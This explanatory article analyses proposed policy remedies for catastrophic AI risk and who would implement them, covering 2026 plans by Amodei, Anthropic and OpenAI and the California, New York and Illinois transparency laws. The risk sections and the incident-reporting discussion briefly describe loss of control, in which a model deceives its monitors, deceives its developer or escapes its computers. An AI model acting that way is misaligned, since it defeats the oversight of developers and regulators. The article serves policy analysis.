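# Policy remedies for catastrophic AI risk and who would implement them

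## What are the proposed remedies, and what does it mean to ask who would carry them out?

Policy remedies for catastrophic AI risk are measures meant to prevent, limit or pay for very large harms from advanced AI. Legislators, AI companies and outside writers have proposed many of them since 2023. That year, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publicly argued for licensing the most powerful models, and governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. The US federal government has since come to oppose state regulation of AI, while California, New York and Illinois have gone ahead with their own laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

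Proposed remedies are often vague about who would carry them out, and they have no effect until somebody does. A ban on dangerous models needs an office that can tell which models are dangerous, and a treaty needs someone to notice when a country breaks it.

### The risks and their legal definition

Cyberattacks are the most familiar danger. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. With such a model, attackers could attack banks, hospitals or power grids with far fewer skilled people than they once needed.

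Biological weapons are hard to make, partly because few people have the practical knowledge. The fear is that an AI model would supply it, including the advice an experienced scientist would give after a failed experiment. Laws usually group this danger with those from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user and they cannot stop it. Such a model might deceive the people who monitor it or escape from the computers it runs on.

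AI that speeds up AI research does no damage of its own, but it makes the other three dangers worse. Developers use their models to write code and run experiments, and as the models get better at this, the next ones arrive sooner. Testers, legislators and the developers' own safety staff would then have less time to deal with each new set of abilities.

Laws need a sharper definition than "very large harms". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and contains a typical American one. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single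 incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An attack on a bank might fall outside the Act's definition if a gang steered the model by hand, because humans would have supervised the attack. The definition also excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents and information that people could find in much the same form in public sources. It does not list faster AI research, although the Act does require the largest developers to summarize for the state the risks they see in their internal use of their own models.

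The same Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, so it is convenient for a law, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. California's legislators acknowledged in the Act's preamble that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can designate smaller models individually. According to CSIS, it also counts a wider set of harms, including violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure.

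### The families of remedy

The proposals fall into seven families:

- Transparency laws make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and leave the decision to release a model with the developer.
- Testing means that a government body or an outside auditor examines a model for dangerous abilities.
- Licensing and stop orders let a public body refuse the release of a model, or halt its training or use.
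- Taxes would take a share of the money that AI earns, or put a price on the computing power behind it.
- Liability and insurance make developers pay for harm, through the courts or through premiums.
- Company self-restraint means that developers delay, limit or withhold models of their own accord.
- International limits are agreements between states on what anyone may build, with some means of checking.

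Most of these remedies aim to prevent a catastrophe. Licensing, stop orders, self-restraint and international limits would do so directly, by keeping dangerous models from being built or used. Testing and transparency laws do so indirectly, by producing information that someone else has to act on. Liability and insurance mainly distribute the costs after the harm, though a company that expects to pay may take more care beforehand. Taxes mainly distribute the gains from AI, and would prevent harm only if they were heavy enough to slow development. Many writers combine several kinds of remedy in one plan, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has done in his essays.

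### Six questions and one small rule

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, took apart five American proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. A proposal without the means to reach its goal, they wrote, is "merely an aspiration". They also wanted the parts to fit together, so that whoever governs is capable of using the tools that the proposal hands them. Their "how" covers a great deal, and it is easier to test a remedy when the means are listed separately:

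1. Who acts?
2. Under what legal power?
3. With what money and staff?
4. With what information?
5. With what penalty for those who disobey?
6. Who checks the body that acts?

One remedy is to require developers to report serious incidents to the government. This is among the most modest forms of AI regulation, and many of the laws and codes that CSIS compared include some version of it.

A remedy that relies on "the government" has to name a particular office. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. But before the office can act, an engineer at the developer has to notice something odd, and someone senior there has to decide that it counts as a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds. One is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only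 if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights were stolen would have nothing to report under that heading if nobody had yet been hurt.

The office's legal power comes from the Act, which imposes more duties on developers than it grants powers to the office. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The office must review the reports and may pass them on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The Act's section on reporting doesn't authorize the office to demand further documents or halt any activity. If a developer reported that a model was slipping out of control, the office would have to pass the report to another body with the power to intervene, if one exists.

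Reading such a report requires staff who understand AI models, but the section on reporting provides no budget or positions for them. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must report within 24 hours and may choose any appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency, so the first official to read the warning could be a police officer.

Nearly all the information comes from the company, although members of the public can send in reports and employees can do so through a separate channel. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the hardest incident on California's list to discover is one in which a model deceives its own developer. California can seek civil penalties for a breach, but if the company keeps an incident to itself, someone outside has to learn of it first.

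From January 2027, the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents, anonymised and aggregated. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, presumably because they may contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses attackers could use. Journalists and researchers will therefore find it hard to tell whether the office did anything about a given incident.

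### Why sound policies fail in execution

These gaps, like most, do not come from bad faith. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973) follows a project by the US Economic Development Administration in Oakland, California, that was meant to create permanent jobs for minority residents. Under the plan, the agency would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire local people.

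*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the agency had its funding, local leaders seemed well disposed and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened in Oakland. Pressman and Wildavsky found the causes to be "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give their approval, and agreements had to hold once reached. *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977) illustrates how the number of participants grew. Few of the unemployed had the skills the planned projects required, so the projects needed training programmes, which brought in the Department of Labor. A task force of young officials pressed for speed, while the agency's staff in Washington apparently felt no such urgency.

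Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disputed the verdict of failure, writing to the *New York Times* that a port terminal and an industrial park had brought more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them for minority workers. Miernyk thought the dispute was hard to settle because the regular employment figures combined five counties. The case is better evidence of delay than of wasted money.

To explain the delay, Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances, points at which some participant had to agree before the project could go on. If each clearance is granted with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of getting all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

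| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 (about 1 in 6 million) |
| 0.95 | 0.028 (about 1 in 36) |
| 0.99 | 0.49 (about 1 in 2) |

Even if each participant agrees 99 times out of 100, the project has no better than an even chance of success. The textbook *Implementing Public Policy* (Hill and Hupe, 2025) makes the general point that small deficits along a chain of agencies add up to a large shortfall.

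The rule on incident reports depends on a shorter chain of perhaps eight steps. An engineer must notice the problem, a manager must take it up, the lawyers must agree that it qualifies, and the company must file on time. Then an official must read the report promptly, understand it and forward it to a body with the power to act, and that body must act. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, a figure chosen for illustration, only 43 per cent of incidents would lead to action.

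Bowen (1982) used the same probability theory and reached a much more optimistic result. The calculation in *Implementation* treats every refusal as final, but in practice officials can ask again. If each attempt at a clearance has a 0.8 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.2^4, or 0.9984. The chance of obtaining all 70 clearances is then 0.9984^70, or 0.89, compared with one in six million when officials get only one attempt at each.

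Clearances are also not independent. People are more willing to join a project that others have already joined, so early agreements can make later ones more likely. If the first ten clearances each have a 0.95 chance, and securing them raises the chance of each of the remaining sixty to 0.999, the whole project has a 56 per cent chance, compared with 2.8 per cent if all seventy had stayed at 0.95. Bowen also advised officials to package several clearances into one decision and to trim the policy so that it needs fewer of them. Hill and Hupe draw another point from her work, which is that the same agencies deal with one another repeatedly, so each has a reason to cooperate now.

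Her reply has limits when the subject is AI. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to ask again, and a developer may release another model while an agency is still on its third attempt. Asking again also does little when a refusal is due to a settled interest or a lack of legal power.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how policies are carried out. Wildavsky had also come to have doubts. For the book's second edition, he and Giandomenico Majone wrote a chapter that treats implementation as evolution, with a policy changing as people put it into practice. So although the arithmetic gives a good reason to count the links in a proposal, it can't reliably forecast whether a particular AI law will work.

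Implementation depends on more than the number of links. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, found that researchers in different fields and countries kept arriving at much the same five factors: the content of the policy, the institutions it must pass through, the commitment of the people who carry it out, their administrative capacity, and the support or resistance of those whose interests it affects. Capacity matters even where everyone is willing. Hill and Hupe describe the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on front-line officials who have too many cases and too little time. These officials fall back on routines, which in effect become the policy. For example, an emergency office with two people to read several hundred incident reports would soon adopt a rule of thumb about which ones to open first.

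Commitment and resistance depend on how much a policy requires. Two other early students of the subject, Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn, expected policies to succeed most when they require only marginal change and the parties agree on their goals. American AI bills so far fit that expectation. CSIS found that the modest bills, which mirror what the companies already do, have become law, while the most demanding have failed. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown requirement.

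## Do the best-known plans say who would act?

Some of the best-known plans for governing AI come from companies that would have to obey them. Dario Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. In June he published a shorter one on policy, together with a legislative framework from Anthropic, and OpenAI issued its own blueprint for a federal law. The June plans describe developers' duties much more exactly than the January essay does, but they still leave large gaps about the officials who would enforce those duties.

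### Amodei's essay of January 2026

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, started from the possibility that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields would arrive within a few years. He worried about AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to build weapons, governments or companies that use it to seize power, and an economy that no longer needs most people's work. He wanted governments to intervene as "surgically" as possible, because regulation binds people who doubt the danger and often backfires. Anthropic had seen rules backfire when it wrote voluntary safety rules for itself, repeatedly setting limits that seemed important in advance and silly afterwards.

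In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei does not say who would carry out most of those remedies.

Amodei would begin with transparency laws, and he cited California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples. He didn't say who enforces them, but readers can look that up in each statute. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and the state's Office of Emergency Services handles incident reports.

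Under Amodei's plan, narrower and stricter rules would follow once the evidence showed which dangers were real, but he gave nobody the job of deciding when that had happened. Developers would disclose what they found, but no official would have to read the disclosures and tell Congress when the law had become too weak. He thought the time for stricter rules on biological weapons might be near. Five months later Amodei, the chief executive of a developer, became the first person to announce that his condition had been met when he declared that the risks had arrived.

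To reduce the risk of biological weapons, Amodei supported a federal rule requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. No such rule existed. He cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He did not say who would inspect the suppliers or what would happen to a company that shipped a dangerous sequence.

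Amodei also wanted developers to run classifiers, programs that detect and block a model's answers about making biological weapons. The classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some Anthropic models. Nothing obliged developers to keep them, and he feared that companies would drop them to save money once a rival had done so. This is a good argument for a binding rule, but such a rule requires an inspector who can tell whether the classifiers are on and working. He mentioned government AI institutes and outside evaluators as possible helpers but did not assign the task to either.

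Amodei was blunter about chips. He wanted the United States to sell no advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and he thought the existing export controls mostly worked. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already administers those controls. Amodei expected them to delay China by a few years at most, since it would eventually make its own chips.

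Philanthropy is the only remedy for which he named the people who would act. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company has promised to match its employees' donations of shares. He described no penalty for donors who break their pledges. Because he expected private giving to fall short, he also called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, but he didn't propose a rate or say who would collect the tax.

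Amodei writes that "AI companies should be carefully watched" without saying in that sentence who should watch them. He argues that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, and he also wants limits on the companies' ties to government. Throughout the essay, his remedies are most specific where an institution already exists, as with chip exports and state transparency laws, and vaguest where someone would have to create one.

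### What Amodei and Anthropic added in June

By June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. He now wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

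The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial test would exclude most small companies. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares the essay's title, the proposal goes beyond California and New York law by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

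Anthropic's proposed incident-reporting rule would fix several weaknesses in California's. Developers would have 15 days to report, as in California, but that period would also start once they learned of facts giving them reason to believe an incident had occurred, so they could not wait for certainty. Theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody had been hurt. Reports would go on to the relevant federal agencies and national laboratories, whereas California's emergency office can choose whether to forward them.

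These reports would go to "a government agency", which Anthropic never identifies. Anthropic explained that other countries and US states might want to adapt the framework, which is a fair reason for a general term. But it wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, where the choice of agency would matter a great deal. CAISI has experience testing models and works with developers by voluntary agreement. A new agency modelled on the FAA could have stronger powers, but it would first have to recruit testers.

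The Agency would have many documents to review. Developers would publish a safety framework, certify every year that they had followed it, and report on their overall risks at least every six months. They would also publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, whenever they released a model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards. Under Anthropic's demanding standard for the risk reports, an outsider who read the public version should judge the level of risk similarly to someone with access to everything the developer knows.

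An independent evaluator would test that claim. Each developer would have to engage at least one within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk and any complaint about the developer's conduct.

Developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic raised this problem and suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high. It also suggested a common industry fund, so that no evaluator would depend on one client. Both ideas are optional, and without them developers would choose their own evaluators.

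The Agency could seek civil penalties from developers that skip an evaluation or fail to report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, but Anthropic gave no percentage. A company with revenue of $20 billion would owe $20 million at 0.1 per cent, which it might treat as a business expense, and $1 billion at 5 per cent.

On the power to stop a model, the essay is firmer than the framework. Amodei wrote that the release of unsafe models should be blocked or reversed. Anthropic agreed that there should be some way to "block or deter" them, but it put the powers under "possible approaches", apart from the recommended provisions, and allowed that policymakers could begin with something lighter. Under the fullest version, the Agency could act in four situations:

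- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

It could then fine the developer, block further model releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

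Anthropic offered several ways to keep the Agency from abusing these powers. The Agency might have to persuade a court to impose each remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies. It would treat all developers alike, and developers could appeal quickly to a judge. Another option would forbid the Agency to act on its own assessment of risk. The Agency could then do nothing if its staff became convinced that a model could help someone build a biological weapon but a qualified evaluator with full access had found the risk acceptable. This restriction would make it hard for an administration to punish a company it disliked, but it would also leave the most important judgement to an evaluator the developer might have hired.

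The largest question Amodei left open was who would do the testing. He wrote that it could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and build up a public body that might later work beside or replace them, although it conceded that a mature field of private evaluators did not yet exist. Neither text contains a budget for the Agency. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a response to the June essay, lists state capacity, testing and taxes among the things that frontier AI needs. Of these, Amodei and Anthropic developed state capacity least.

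Amodei made less progress in saying who would carry out his other remedies. He added wage insurance and a possible universal basic income to his economic ideas, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains, but still didn't say who would collect the taxes. He also proposed that a coalition of democracies share chips and coordinate safety rules, but named no body to run it. He was more specific about fully autonomous weapons, suggesting that a court or a legal review panel might control the off switch.

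### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names CAISI as the implementing body. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it legal authority, with a director who reports to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet-level official. CAISI would test the most capable models before release, write standards and certify private assessors. It would have special hiring powers, staff and data from the national security agencies, and access to classified computers. OpenAI explained more fully than Anthropic who would act and how that body would find its staff.

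It gave CAISI much less power. Testing before release would become compulsory once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but OpenAI did not say who would decide when it had reached that point. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it was short of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

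The United States was gaining a power to block at about the same time, by other means. In June, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The organisation called the result a de facto licensing scheme. OpenAI's blueprint would have written into law a weaker arrangement than the one GPT-5.6 soon faced.

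OpenAI also proposed what it called "reverse federalism". It argued that the states had worked out the main elements of a frontier AI law, and that Congress should adopt them nationally and then pre-empt state laws on the same risks. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, repeated the idea for the company in July and presented it as the groundwork for a US-led global framework.

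The closest reading of the blueprint is a markup from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) went through the provisions one at a time and asked what each would need to work. She concluded that OpenAI had presented a sequence of steps as a list of duties, and that many of the steps depended on things that did not yet exist. Audits require auditors certified by CAISI, and certification requires standards. The standards require a way to measure dangers such as loss of control and AI-driven AI research, and researchers have not agreed on one.

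Pre-emption, by contrast, could take effect as soon as Congress voted for it, in which case the state laws would lapse while CAISI was still hiring. Khan judged that OpenAI had specified pre-emption far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the assessors. But OpenAI's text covers pre-emption in only a sentence or two, and she noted that the key phrase, "the same frontier safety risks", would invite years of litigation. The parts of the plan therefore differ less in detail than in how long they would take. OpenAI also made pre-emption conditional on a federal framework being "in place", so the danger Khan described depends on whether that means Congress has passed the framework or CAISI is able to operate it.

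Anthropic was stricter. It opposed any pre-emption unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and even then federal law would displace state law only on the functions that Congress had taken over. Complying with the federal rules would not make companies immune from state lawsuits. But Anthropic's condition, too, would be met once Congress enacted the regime, so state testing rules could lapse before there were enough qualified evaluators. Both companies could close this gap by adding a clause that kept state law in force until the federal body had completed, say, its first round of evaluations.

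Khan was most troubled by the rule that would automatically permit a model's release if CAISI missed its deadline, because models would be most likely to go unexamined when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could examine only two models in the time allowed and developers submitted four, two could go on sale unexamined, and they might not be the safer two. She suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The main constraint would be money to hire people. By her estimate, a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and running the tests would take a fairly small part of that. Experts whom AI companies also want to hire would cost much more, as would secure computers for classified work.

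Much would also depend on who wrote the tests. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measurements together with the frontier developers, partly from data they supplied. Khan accepted that most of the expertise is inside the companies, but warned that whoever defines a benchmark for dangerous progress also decides what counts as dangerous. She wanted CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. She also asked why private firms paid by the developers should do the audits. Certified private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, but there were only about five frontier developers.

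Other provisions lack what a regulator would need to enforce them. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details from their public reports, and no one would check whether the redactions were justified. They would also have to report "critical safety incidents", but the provisions do not define the term or set a deadline. Khan pointed out that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and that four years later the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. OpenAI also wanted companies to remain liable for severe harms, but it did not say what standard of care would apply or who could sue.

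OpenAI proposed that federal agencies refuse to use frontier models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. This is one of its stronger measures, and it requires no new regulator. The government controls its own purchases, so it could start as soon as such an evaluation existed, and a developer that refused testing would lose a large customer.

### The critics

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wanted the January essay to go further. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) called transparency a fine place to start and asked what would come after it. He complained that Amodei had not made stronger calls to action and had ruled out any remedy that would require much sacrifice. He added that Anthropic had used the language of surgical intervention to argue against modest proposals, including SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom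 vetoed. Amodei has said he has mixed feelings about that bill.

The complaint fits the January text, which postpones every rule beyond transparency until there is more evidence. It fits the June essay less well, because compulsory testing and a power to block releases are a substantial answer to what comes next. But it still partly applies, since Anthropic listed the blocking powers as options, and a legislator who wanted a weak law could drop them and still claim to have followed the framework. Mowshowitz's broader objection, that Amodei treats a serious slowdown as impossible, also stands. Amodei argued in January that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and that no one had any meaningful way to enforce a halt. A critic answering him would have to show who could enforce one.

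In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz took a "glass half full" view of OpenAI's statement that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, but said the statement did not convey the full scope of the problem.

In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Kevin Frazier (2026), a law scholar at the University of Texas, praised Amodei for asking for evidence before regulation and directed most of his criticism at the states. Legislators in Utah and Washington, for example, wanted AI companion services to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they were talking to a machine. Frazier doubted that anyone knew whether the reminders worked. He wanted such laws to fund data collection on their effects and to include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless the legislature renews them.

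Neither of the June plans contains a sunset clause, so under both the law would continue indefinitely. Anthropic did ask for a yearly review of which developers the rules should cover, and OpenAI wanted institutions that update their standards over time. A sunset clause would give Congress a regular chance to check the regulator, and OpenAI in particular says little about who would do that. But the protection could lapse by accident if Congress was deadlocked when the law came up for renewal. A lapse would matter less for a rule on chatbot reminders than for one on biological weapons. A compulsory public review on a fixed date would produce much of the same evidence without the risk of a lapse.

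Frazier also worried about small firms. Amodei had said that SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Frazier replied that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden. The objection is weak against Anthropic's framework, since a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an evaluator. OpenAI promised to protect startups but set no threshold, so nobody can yet tell which companies its rules would burden. Khan compared OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup would reach just as it caught up with the leaders.

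Other critics pointed to the companies' own interests. Quartz said Amodei's warning came from a podium "built out of venture capital", and even Frazier, who admired the essay, reminded policymakers that Amodei had a large stake in the outcome. This criticism has some merit. Transparency laws require Anthropic's rivals to do what it already does, and a rule on classifiers would stop competitors from undercutting it by leaving them out. CSIS's finding that only the modest state bills pass is also what one would expect if companies can accept those bills and resist the rest.

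But a proposal can suit a company and still be sound, and Anthropic's has several provisions that would hurt the company. Fines would rise with its revenue, injured people could still sue it under state law, and a regulator might be able to halt its next release. A better sign of self-interest is which decisions the companies would keep for themselves. Under Anthropic's plan, the main one is the choice of evaluator, unless legislators adopt random assignment. Developers would keep more decisions under OpenAI's plan. They would pick their auditors, decide on redactions, help write the tests and make the final decision on release.

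Tax Research UK, a British blog on tax and economics, found the January essay rambling but took its main point to be that AI is gaining power before society has the institutions to govern it. This is a fair summary of Amodei's diagnosis, and it makes the essay's omission of those institutions harder to excuse, because a plan to address a lack of institutions should explain which ones to build.

Neither of Amodei's essays gives the United Nations a role. He doubted that most international cooperation on AI would work, except possibly on biological weapons, where treaties already exist and even dictatorships have reason to fear an attack. An engineered pandemic could harm countries outside his coalition of democracies as much as its members, yet those countries would have had no say in the rules meant to prevent it. A proposal that named the United Nations would still have to specify a body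 within it, and member states would have to give that body the power to inspect developers, which no part of the organisation has.

### Can a plan leave the design to legislators?

An author can reply to all these complaints that essays set aims and legislators design institutions. OpenAI said much the same in its blueprint, where it offered principles and expected others to refine the details. Some legislators have done so. In July 2026, within weeks of the two companies' plans, the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) published a summary of her FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This officer would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The bill would also set 180-day deadlines for starting work on three sets of rules.

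The reply is correct about details of this kind. Legislators routinely decide which department houses an office, what it may spend and how large a fine can be, and they know more than AI companies about how agencies work. There is also good reason to keep a developer from writing its own regulator's budget. Khan argued that policymakers must be able to develop policy themselves, since a legislature that merely ratifies company proposals is not making a democratic choice.

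Missing details matter more when they change what the remedy is. An evaluator that can stop a release is a different institution from one that can only publish its opinion, and a plan that leaves the choice open has not yet proposed either. Legislators also can't settle scientific questions. Congress can order CAISI to measure loss of control, but it can't supply a method for doing so. In January, Amodei made stricter rules conditional on stronger evidence, and in June, OpenAI made them conditional on CAISI's capacity. Plans like these should specify who decides whether the condition has been met. Otherwise the stricter rules may never take effect, even if nobody rejects them.

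Amodei opened the June essay with the complaint that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances very quickly. If he is right, he also can't leave much for legislators to invent, because each institution they have to design uses up time that he believes is short. Haste is risky too, because Khan expects that Congress, given a ready-made plan, will be tempted to pass the parts that are hardest to undo, especially pre-emption. A plan that started with the slow work, funding the testers and developing the measurements before displacing any state law, would partly address both concerns.

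The table sets out how far each plan answers the six questions.

| Question | Amodei, January 2026 | Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Existing offices for transparency laws and chip controls; donors for philanthropy; nobody named for the rest | An unnamed government agency, with private or public evaluators | CAISI, with private assessors that it certifies |
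| Under what legal power? | State transparency laws and export controls; later rules left open | Power to seek penalties; several options for blocking or restricting models | Compulsory testing once CAISI has the capacity; no power to block |
| With what money and staff? | No public budget or staff | No agency budget; possible public or pooled funding for evaluators | "Sufficient funding" with no sum; special hiring powers and help from other agencies |
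| With what information? | Developers' disclosures | Risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days, evaluators with access to models and unredacted reports | CAISI's own tests, yearly audits, periodic technical assessments, incident reports with no deadline |
| With what penalty? | None given | Civil penalties that rise with revenue, at no stated rate; possible bans on further releases | Unspecified "enforceable consequences"; liability for severe harms; loss of federal customers |
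| Who checks the body that acts? | No answer for a regulator | Courts, with optional limits on the agency's discretion | A legal deadline for each evaluation; no appeal or outside review described |

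## What do transparency laws require, and who enforces them?

Amodei, Anthropic and OpenAI all built their plans on transparency laws that American states had already passed. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the laws of New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules also let a regulator examine a model and demand changes to it.

### What disclosure is meant to achieve

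Outsiders cannot see how an AI company tests its models or what the tests find. The major developers published safety frameworks before any law required it, but California's legislators wrote in the preamble to SB 53 that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A legal requirement gives researchers, journalists and officials the same kind of document from every large developer, so they can compare companies.

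Publication also lets states enforce developers' safety commitments. Before 2026, a developer that quietly dropped a commitment risked little more than bad press. California's Attorney General can now sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, and the attorneys general of New York and Illinois will soon have the same power.

Supporters also expect disclosure to inform later rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature that had written specific safety tests into law in 2025 might well have picked the wrong ones. After several years of reports, legislators could see which practices careful developers share and require them of all developers.

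Somebody still has to read the documents, bring the cases and write the later rules. The three states have divided this work differently.

### The three state laws

All three laws use California's computing threshold for a frontier model and cover a company as soon as it begins to train one. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

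A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Under SB 53, the framework has to explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards.

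This arrangement gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because a promise to weigh test results carefully is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a model passes a certain test. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. It could weaken a safeguard, release a model a week later, and explain the change three weeks after that.

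Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders may have no time to object before the public can use the model.

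Developers run new models internally before they sell them, so the most dangerous model may be one that the public cannot use yet. California, New York and Illinois therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to the change.

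| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, released or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | The same thresholds as California |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework and a transparency report for each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |
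| What must they report to the state? | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a disclosure statement every year |
| Which office receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
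| How fast? | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| If lives are in imminent danger? | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority |
| Which employees does the law protect? | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | No provision | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
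| Who can sue for penalties? | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

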